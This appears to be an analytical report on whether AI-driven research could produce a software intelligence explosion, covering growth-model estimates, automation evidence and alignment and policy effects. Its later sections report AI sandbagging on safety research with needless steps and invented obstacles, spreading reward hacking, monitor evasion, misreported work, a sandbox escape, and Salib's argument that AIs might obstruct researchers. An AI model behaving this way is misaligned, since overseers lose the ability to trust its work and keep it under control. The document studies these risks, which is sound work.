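The fourth row's r of 0.10 would rule out an explosion. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since scale-dependent innovations could still produce gains with today's stock of compute.

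Chan and colleagues note that estimates of r also mostly ignore improvements from training after pretraining and from better tools for finished models. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of improvement across the whole process of building a model, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. If research effort triples each year, these give values of r of 1.1 and 2.1.

### When progress is not steady

The simple ratio is wrong if progress is speeding up. The equation for the change in g_A then gives:

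r = g_A ÷ g_R + (change in g_A) ÷ (β × g_R)

Suppose the pace of progress doubles every three years, β is 0.5 and research effort grows by 0.86 log points a year. A simple ratio of 1.07 would then correspond to a true r of about 1.6.

Progress seems to have sped up recently. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because that measure limits models to five attempts and gives them no outside tools. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days from 2023.

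A second error works in the other direction. If AI systems already do some of the research, effort is growing faster than staff numbers, and r is lower than the ratio implies. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, a rate of at least 9.2 log points a year. It has not published what percentage of research spending those agents account for. If it is 1%, they add about 0.09 log points a year to the growth of research effort. If it is 10%, they add 0.92, enough to cut an r of 1.0 almost in half.

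The two growth rates should also cover the same period, but they rarely do. Tadepalli, for example, divides efficiency growth by growth in staff since late 2022, but measures efficiency growth partly over the decade from 2012 and partly from April 2024 to November 2025.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's model also requires a return above one for capability. There is no complete list of research tasks, so nobody can directly measure the share that AI can do. Tadepalli instead infers the growth of that share from METR's time horizon.

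Since 2023 the horizon has grown by 1.93 log points a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this to software and the rest to growing training compute, which would not grow in a software intelligence explosion. The next step assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. It also assumes that the share of research time spent on tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the horizon then automates 60% of the remaining human work, since 2^(−1.31) is 0.40. With σ = 0.61, the capability return is:

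(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Using unrounded inputs, Tadepalli gets 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

This return looks comfortably above one, but two of the inputs have little support. The exponent of 1.31 is based on the 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, the exponent drops to 0.52, which would lower the capability return to about 1.4. The value of σ comes from another model of AI automation, because no one has estimated it for research tasks. Setting σ to zero alone would lower the return to about 1.35, and making both changes would lower it to 0.53.

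The time horizon may also exaggerate how much research AI can do. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research, and the time horizon requires only a 50% success rate.

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of draws. The capability return alone exceeded one in 37%, the efficiency return alone in 7%, and neither in 7%.

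The 49% figure is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it is not a 49% chance of an explosion, as Tadepalli also warns. Other reasonable choices would change it. The share of draws in which the efficiency return exceeds one would rise from 56% to about three-quarters if all the weight were on the inference estimate, and would fall to almost zero if all the weight were on innovations that work at any scale. The figure also assumes that the model itself is correct, including its omission of experimental compute.

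The simulation is more useful for deciding what to measure. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask a different question, whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities around the loop:

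r × (research effort gained per point of capability) × (points gained per log point of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They set r at one, as above. From the relationship between models' scores and their training compute, they estimate that one log point of efficiency, a 2.7-fold gain, adds about 6.5 points. This assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal proportional increase in compute. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least:

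1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.154 log points, or roughly 15%

To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence of any gain. The increase per point is:

4^(1/16) = 1.09, or about 9%

Multiplying 0.087 log points by 6.5 gives 0.56 for the whole loop, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Reaching that threshold would have taken an almost twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

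The real gain was probably less than fourfold, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Labour is also only one input to research. If labour had a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in its productivity would raise research effort by only 3% per point.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If all of the gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

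The conclusion also depends on r, and one published estimate is enough to reverse it. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8% and the reported gain would just exceed it. However, that value is based on a count of authors and leaves out compute, so it doesn't fit well with the rest of the calculation.

Companies could check the 9% figure against their own spending. If each additional point of capability is worth as much to research as γ% more inference compute, and a company spends efficiently, then each point raises research effort by γ% multiplied by inference's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 15 to 30 from older data. With a γ of 30, a company would reach the 15% threshold once it spent about half its research budget on inference to run AI researchers. With a γ of 15, it would fall just short even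 if it spent the whole budget that way. No company has published the share of its research budget that goes to inference.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an eleven-week study of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, using confidential research, interviews and performance data from unreleased models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before.

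METR estimated that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, the news site stol.it reported in *KI macht sich selber besser*. On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from a faster expansion of training compute. But it found that AI could not yet contribute substantially to the most important stages of training without human help.

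This is better evidence than engineers' opinions of their own productivity, because it starts from what the models can do. It still measures the pace of progress rather than r, because a one-off gain in AI labour could cause the same acceleration. Anthropic's staff and compute also kept growing, so the study can't show whether the acceleration would continue without that growth. METR looked for bottlenecks and strong diminishing returns and reported none, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check how strong that evidence is.

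### OpenAI's pretraining losses

OpenAI has released data on pretraining, an earlier stage of development in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is lower when a model predicts the next token more accurately. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that solved open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of 37% every time, and 0.76 to 47%.

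Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for METR, that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Part of this contrast comes from an unusually slow earlier period. At 0.022 a year, covering the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, but scored little better. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through post-training and reasoning, which the measure leaves out. The sevenfold figure therefore does not mean that AI progress as a whole became seven times as fast.

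The data may also contain errors. During the period, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz raises the concern that the figures may not correct for this. The sample of code is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

The losses measure the output of research and compute together, so they don't give r either. To estimate r, researchers would need to know how much compute each model used, how much of the improvement came from better algorithms, and how fast research effort grew. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. If that is right, much of the acceleration comes from investment in inputs that would stay fixed in a software intelligence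 explosion.

Even a correct series for the loss would need careful conversion into growth in compute and efficiency. In the usual scaling laws, the loss approaches a minimum as compute or efficiency grows, and each further reduction of the same size takes a larger proportional increase than the last. A steady fall in the loss would therefore mean that the combined growth of compute and efficiency was speeding up. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that nobody knows the minimum, which makes the size of this effect uncertain.

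### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic estimates that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over. The estimate measures how much of the work is automated, but not how much faster algorithms improve as a result. Under this weighting, an hour of routine debugging counts as much as an hour spent on the idea behind a new training method. AI could therefore take over most of the hours while people still do the few that the growth of A depends on.

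Anthropic's estimate can still serve as a rough check on Tadepalli's capability return. The share of work that people led fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a rate of 0.70 log points a year. Putting that into Tadepalli's formula gives:

0.70 ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 2.1

If only 46% of the change came from software, the return would be about 0.96 instead of 3.45. The comparison is loose, because the model counts a task as automated once AI can do it, whereas Anthropic's measure presumably counts what AI actually does. Five months is also a very short period. Still, the comparison suggests that the capability condition may be harder to meet than the baseline estimate implies.

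In the same model, if 26% of research is automated, people have to do the rest, and σ is 0.61, even unlimited AI labour would raise research capacity to at most 2.2 times its original level. Progress would speed up by less than that if researchers duplicated one another's work. A doubling of the pace at Anthropic is therefore near the top of what this level of automation could explain.

Other measures of automation are easier to collect but further from research progress. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, twice the productivity gain that the company's engineers reported. But writing code is only part of research, and a longer program isn't necessarily better.

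Choosing what to try next may matter more. In one comparison at Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. This measures ability at one part of the job. To estimate a return from it, researchers would have to measure how much faster a project goes when AI makes those decisions.

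## When must a forecast take alignment into account?

An AI system that can do research well may still do it carelessly, cheat or refuse. The growth models leave this out by assuming that every AI researcher works as hard and as honestly as it can. Yudkowsky set alignment aside so that people could study the returns separately. Whether a forecaster can do the same depends on how much AI labour a developer loses to such behaviour, and on whether the loss grows as AI improves.

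### A test for anything a model leaves out

A small change to the standard growth model shows why the growth of the loss matters. The change is an illustration, not a published result. Let φ be the share of AI research labour that a developer can actually use, so that research labour is φ × K × A instead of K × A. The growth rate is then:

growth rate of A = δ × φ^λ × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

Suppose φ is always 0.5, because half of the AI researchers' work is useless. With λ = 0.6, progress runs at 0.5^0.6, or 66%, of its full speed. Everything takes about one and a half times as long, but progress still accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently, whenever r exceeds one.

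Now suppose φ starts at one and falls in proportion to A^(−ψ). Usable labour grows only as fast as A^(1−ψ), and the condition for acceleration becomes:

r × (1 − ψ) > 1

If r is 1.2, acceleration disappears once ψ reaches one-sixth, which means the usable share shrinks by about 11% with each doubling of A. The usable workforce is still growing at that point, but too slowly for progress to accelerate while ideas get harder to find. After ten doublings of A, it is about 320 times its original size, compared with about 1,000 times if all the labour were usable.

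The table uses the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, in which the first doubling takes four months if all AI labour is usable.

| Usable share of AI labour | Share after 10 doublings | Months for 10 doublings | Months for 20 doublings | Does progress accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 100% | 30 | 45 | Yes |
| Always 50% | 50% | 45 | 68 | Yes |
| 100%, shrinking by 11% per doubling | 31% | 41 | 83 | No, it stays steady |
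| 100%, shrinking by 20% per doubling | 11% | 58 | 169 | No, it slows down |

Over the first ten doublings, losing half the labour from the start is worse than losing 11% per doubling, but over twenty doublings it is better. A forecaster who knew only the current loss could not tell which case applied.

Most estimates of r are close enough to one that small losses matter. The usable share would have to shrink by only about 4% per doubling to cancel the acceleration at Tadepalli's value of 1.07, and by 28% at Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models.

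The share could also rise as developers make AI more reliable. If r were 0.8, a rise of 19% per doubling would be enough for progress to accelerate. But a share that started at 50% would reach 100% after four doublings, and progress would then slow down. If the share instead fell for a while and then levelled off at 30%, progress would be permanently slower than if the share had not fallen. Once the share levelled off, though, progress would again accelerate if r exceeded one.

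Other factors can end the process, whatever the value of r. If each new generation of AI had a 5% chance of being the last, the process would have about a 60% chance of continuing past the tenth. A forecaster has to estimate the chance of the process ending separately, because the growth equation doesn't include it. For any factor that a model omits, a forecaster can therefore ask whether it changes the speed of progress, changes the condition for acceleration, or could end the process.

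### Would an AI want a better successor?

AI motives could affect whether recursive self-improvement continues. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all AIs will want to improve themselves, because lasting improvements help a system reach its goals throughout its future. Bostrom likewise counted self-improvement among the few aims useful for almost any goal. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, also predicts that AIs will improve themselves if they can, though not necessarily in ways that people would like.

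Omohundro added that many changes would be bad from the system's own point of view. The law professor Peter Salib (2024) builds on this problem in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that if highly capable AI is dangerous to people because its goals may differ from theirs, it is dangerous to the AI that creates it for the same reason.

Salib imagines a paperclip-making AI that trains a more capable successor. It could copy its objective into the successor, but if that objective rewards each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. They could share a single objective instead, but a system doesn't necessarily learn to value what its training rewards. The first AI might have come to value bending metal, because that was how it earned its rewards. Its successor might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient, and come to value casting. The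 successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would regard it as a dangerous failure.

AI systems have made this kind of mistake in practice. Researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world where keys were scarcer than chests. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting every key, although half were useless. An AI that wanted to pass on its real goals would first have to find them among billions of parameters, which people can't yet do either.

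An AI could instead improve itself in small steps and undo any step that changed its goals. Salib replies that the changed AI would want to keep its new goals, so it would have no reason to undo the step.

Salib argues that whether an AI chooses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor. He expects recognising the risk to come first, because most people can understand that risk, and aligning a successor to come last, because nobody has managed it. An AI would then decline to improve itself until it had solved alignment, so Salib predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AIs can influence it. If alignment turned out to be easier than improvement, AIs would not have this reason to wait, but people could probably align them too.

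The argument works better for training new models than for reducing the compute that existing ones need. Doing so leaves a model's goals unchanged and lets a developer run more copies, which is all that the equation L = K × A requires. Salib warns that the copies could compete if each cares only about its own output. But developers already run many copies of each model, so a few more would add little new danger.

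A reluctant AI would also need the power to refuse. Salib suggests that AIs could coordinate by showing one another their code, and could obstruct human researchers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their programs. But he concedes that people may build more capable systems anyway. Developers could retrain a reluctant model or give the work to a different one.

There is little sign so far of the plateau that Salib predicted. AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, and in November OpenAI released its first model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A forecaster therefore needs a reason to expect refusals to begin. Salib could still be right, because today's systems may not have the stable, long-term goals that his argument assumes.

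An AI's eagerness to improve itself is no reason to raise the models' forecasts, because they already assume that developers use all the available AI labour for research. Its eagerness would matter if people tried to stop the self-improvement and the AI continued without them. A reluctant AI could end self-improvement if developers could neither retrain nor replace it. Otherwise, its reluctance would reduce the share of AI labour that developers could use.

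### Less effort on safety research

AI systems can also withhold effort without refusing. In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project made no progress for days until a researcher switched to another model.

In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes the study that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, framed as either safety research or AI capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

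The two versions used technically identical code and differed only in names, comments and documentation, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Open refusals explain little of the gap between them, which was still 5 percentage points without those refusals. Excluding runs in which Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help reduced the gap only to 4.7 points, but it fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI excluded every run in which Astra had expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

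OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation for the gap. Some safety research, such as training a model to evade monitoring, looks harmful, and telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, although it could not rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, but OpenAI did not establish the exact cause.

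If all AI research lost the same share of its output, φ would be about 10 ÷ 16, or 0.63, and with λ = 0.6 progress would run at about three-quarters of its full speed. But the loss was in safety research, and capabilities research is more likely to raise A, so the study gives little reason to lower a forecast of algorithmic efficiency. The result also does not fit the pattern that Salib's argument suggests, since an AI that feared more capable successors should hold back on capabilities research.

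The gap would be more worrying if it were part of a trend, and it may be, because the earlier model didn't have it. If every new generation lost that much again, across all research, the losses would cancel the acceleration at an r of 1.2 unless A doubled more than four times between generations. Two models can't establish a trend, though, and a score on a marking scheme is only a rough measure of useful labour.

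### Cheating that spreads

The standard model assumes that a larger AI workforce is as reliable as a smaller one. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code specifically to pass a test, and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

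Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared their submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. A single sentence could also prompt lone agents to cheat: 30 out of 68 did so after reading that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests.

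Catching the cheats was only partly effective. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats in the shared record cheated too. These agents may have been both copying a method that worked and following what the team appeared to tolerate.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. With one planted cheater, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

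This suggests how the usable share could fall as AI improves. With fixed chips, a higher A means more AI researchers, and a larger team is more likely to contain at least one cheater whom the others can copy. If each agent had a 0.1% chance of cheating unprompted, a team of 256 would have a 23% chance of containing a cheater, and a team of 5,000 would almost certainly contain one. Once every team had one, further growth would make little difference, so the usable share would level off. Cheating would then slow progress without changing the long-run condition for acceleration.

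The experiments also show some limits to the spread. Team size alone had almost no effect. In teams of 256 with nothing to copy, at most 2 of 159 agents cheated. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Agents who continued the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again, but this effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

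Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

AI agents sometimes police one another. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. One agent found a way to fool the proof checker by redefining mathematical symbols, and the trick spread through a shared library and private messages. Other agents checked suspicious proofs, warned their peers, filed complaints and suggested repairs.

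Neither OpenAI nor Vaid measured the effect of this behaviour on overall AI progress. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Also, no honest agent could pass the faulty test, whereas an honest researcher can often find a real improvement. To estimate φ, a company would need to record how much AI work turns out to be useful in real projects. To estimate ψ, it would need to repeat the measurement as its models improved and its teams of agents grew.

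### Who checks the work?

Developers can recover some of the lost labour by checking AI researchers' work, but checking also uses labour and compute. If a fixed number of people have to approve everything, and each piece of work always takes them equally long, the amount of usable research can't grow, however many AI researchers there are. In that case ψ in the formula is one, and progress slows as it would with a fixed human staff. In the example above, a thousandfold improvement would take about 31 years instead of two and a half.

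With an r of 1.2, progress could accelerate only if the same people checked at least 78% more AI work each time A doubled, which means spending 44% less time on each piece. They might check only a sample, or look mainly at results that a computer can't test. Verifying that a research direction is a dead end, or that a new model has no hidden aims, is much harder than verifying that a training program runs faster.

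People may also get worse at checking. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over more research, humans could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. Human checking could then take more effort even if the number of errors stayed the same.

An alternative is to have AI check AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors that use little compute examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, although the figure varies widely between tasks.

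If checking added a 20% compute overhead to all the AI research of a developer with a fixed stock of chips, about 83% of its inference compute would remain for the research itself. With λ = 0.6, progress would be about 10% slower, and the condition for acceleration would not change. The overhead would cancel the acceleration at r = 1.2 only if it rose from 20% to 35% during one doubling of A, to 51% during the next, and so on. After ten doublings, the developer would be using almost three units of compute on checking for every unit of research.

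It is unclear whether costs will rise like that. In Vaid's experiment, the model that cheated also served as the reviewer and caught almost every cheat, so a checker doesn't always need to be more capable than the system it checks. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Such omissions mean that its reports need more checking.

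An investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows how difficult that can be. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on the test. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because analysing the data by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

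Safety problems can also halt work temporarily. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI says its new security requirements added great cost and delay to its research. A single two-week pause delays later progress by up to two weeks without changing the shape of the curve. If developers needed such a pause for every generation of models, it would set a minimum generation time.

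Stopping a release has less effect on the feedback loop, because a company can still use an unreleased model for research. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it too often exceeded what users had authorised and did not report its work reliably enough. OpenAI did not say whether it would continue testing the model internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

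### The same curve with a different outcome

Neither algorithmic efficiency nor capability measures what an AI system is trying to achieve. Two developers could therefore have identical growth curves even if one has built systems that pursue its aims and the other has built systems that only appear to. Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but could also end with people losing control of AI. A forecast of which outcome will happen has to take alignment into account, even if it predicts the growth curve perfectly.

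Alignment problems can also change the outcome if they slow only safety research. In the example with an r of 1.2 and fully usable AI labour, efficiency rises 32-fold in 17 months. Suppose that systems at that level would be safe only with a new alignment method, and that AI researchers working at full effort would finish the method in 15 months, two months before it was needed. If they did safety research at ten-sixteenths of that pace, as Astra's scores might suggest, they would take 24 months and finish seven months too late, even though the growth curve would be the same.

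## When must a forecast take companies and governments into account?

Growth models take most human decisions as given, including the decisions to buy chips, assign them to research and let each new AI system work on the next one. In 2026, companies and governments reversed several such decisions at short notice. Whether a forecaster can ignore such changes depends on where they enter the equations and how far ahead the forecast extends.

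### Where decisions enter the equations

As with alignment, a decision can change the speed of progress, change the condition for acceleration or end the process.

| Decision | What it changes in the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Build fewer data centres | Amount of compute | Slower progress, and no acceleration if it depended on new chips |
| Give customers a larger but fixed share of compute | Compute left for research | Slower progress |
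| Give customers an ever-growing share | Compute left for research | Slower progress, and possibly no acceleration |
| Review every new system before it does research | Generation time | Little effect at first, but growth can't exceed a fixed rate |
| Pause for a few weeks | Starting date of later cycles | A delay |
| Ban AI systems from AI research | AI labour | The loop ends wherever the ban holds |

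Losing a fixed share of research compute slows progress but doesn't change the condition for acceleration, as with the monitoring overhead described earlier. A limit on new data centres has a larger effect if acceleration depends on buying chips with AI revenue. In the earlier example of economic feedback loops, the total was 1.09 with growing purchases of compute and data, and 0.67 without them.

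The same thing happens in Hoffman's model in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. An AI project divides its effort between improving its own software, S, and earning money to buy hardware, H. Its intelligence is S^a × H^b, and the best share of effort to spend on software is a ÷ (a + b), whatever hardware costs. Growth is singular if a + b is above one. With a = b = 0.6, the project spends half its effort on each and growth is singular. If a government stopped it from buying hardware, only a would count, and the percentage growth rate of its intelligence would fall over time.

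The cancellations mentioned earlier, of at least 20 American data centre projects in three months, are hard to include in such a model. The number of projects doesn't show how much compute developers lost, and they may build elsewhere. A broad ban on new data centres would be easier to include. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a political backlash against AI could lead to such bans.

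The division of compute between research and customers has a limited effect as long as the shares are stable. A company that raised research's share from 50% to 80% would make progress about a third faster with λ = 0.6, but it could not raise the share that much again. A growing share for customers could prevent acceleration, as could a shrinking share of usable AI labour.

In the model, a review sets a minimum time for each generation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. Suppose the review before internal use takes a month, and each generation doubles efficiency. In the example where the first doubling takes four months and r is 1.2, the review lengthens the first doubling by 25% and the twentieth by about 100%. Ten doublings take 40 months instead of 30. Growth can no longer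 become infinite at a fixed date, because every generation takes at least a month. A company could reduce the delay by saving up more improvements for each generation.

The longer the process takes, the more likely it is that someone stops it altogether. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that governments impose a lasting ban. The chance that a ban comes before a thousandfold improvement is then 43% if the improvement takes 30 months, but only about 5% if it takes three. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing any measures in advance, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

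### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training in an isolated environment exploited a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API were unaffected, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026). Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* in The Insider.

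This pause directly affected the feedback loop, because a model that can't use tools can't run experiments. But 11 days matter little to a forecast measured in years. They would matter more if research were already running ten times as fast, because the company would then lose as much progress as it now makes in almost four months.

The incident probably set OpenAI back by more than 11 days. The company decided not to restart the training run in which the agent escaped, so it had to start a new one. It has also used a vast amount of compute on AI agents that search for weaknesses in its training environments, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. That compute could otherwise have been used for capabilities research.

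The pause was OpenAI's second in three months, after it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks following the Hugging Face incident. A company that stopped all its research for 25 days in every quarter would progress at about 73% of full speed. If more capable models caused more incidents, pauses would take up a growing share of the time and could eventually prevent acceleration.

Companies may also slow down without an incident. Anthropic delayed pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

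### Withholding a model from customers

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, as the legal publication Lawfare reported. This was a more dramatic intervention than OpenAI's pause, but it may have had less effect on the pace of research. If Anthropic's researchers could still use the two models, the withdrawal affected the self-improvement loop only through lost revenue. Nineteen days is about 5% of a year, so even a complete loss of sales would have reduced future compute only slightly, unless it frightened investors.

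Limits on release reduce a company's income and what it learns from customers, but the company can continue research with unreleased models. During OpenAI's September pause, by contrast, the company's most important research stopped while the public noticed no change in its products. A forecaster who follows only public releases could therefore miss both a slowdown and an acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that existing reporting rules either inadequately cover the internal use of models for AI research or don't specify what companies must report.

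Several proposed limits would act on the loop itself. Independent evaluators could test AI systems before companies use them internally, which would lengthen each cycle. Governments could also limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. If that limit were a fixed percentage, capabilities could grow no faster than exponentially, whatever the value of r. Fist and colleagues suggest a threshold beyond which companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and wider use of existing AI. A growth model would represent this as a fall in research's share of compute once AI reached a certain level.

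### How long can a leader stay ahead?

When one company slows down, its rivals may not. What happens to its lead depends on how quickly they can copy one another.

Suppose the leader's own research would make its models three times as good each year, and a follower's research would make its models twice as good. Copying the leader also closes half of the follower's remaining gap, measured in doublings, over a fixed period. The table gives the lead at which copying balances the leader's faster research. This simple model is an illustration, not a published result.

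| Time for copying to close half the gap | Lead at today's pace | Lead if both do research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 6 months | 1.3-fold | 19-fold |
| 1 year | 1.8-fold | 350-fold |
| Never | Keeps growing | Keeps growing much faster |

A lead barely noticeable today could become enormous if research sped up but copying did not. Copying might speed up too, since better AI could help a follower reconstruct a rival's methods.

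Yudkowsky noted that developers have little reason to keep an innovation secret if they can earn more by selling it to many others. He still thought one project would probably pull far ahead, mainly because he expected very high returns on cognitive investment. But he acknowledged that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing improvements, and he gave some weight to Hanson's argument that AI designs would become more alike.

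Hoffman adds that a project can pull far ahead of everyone else only if self-improvement is its fastest route to progress. If it could improve faster by trading with the rest of the economy, its progress would depend on everyone else's. Secrecy again matters, because rivals that can license the best algorithms can assemble an equally advanced AI whenever it is profitable.

Partial copying happens between American and Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, judging by release dates. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, training on a stronger model's outputs, seems to recover about half of that lead. Chinese developers can also learn from published research, gossip and stolen secrets, and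 can buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old.

These estimates rest on little evidence, but they suggest that a leader can slow down without losing all of its lead. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer to learn from them. The gap between the two countries' released models might then hardly change, while the gap between their unreleased models grew. ChinaTalk expects limits on American research itself to reduce the lead, though probably not to eliminate it.

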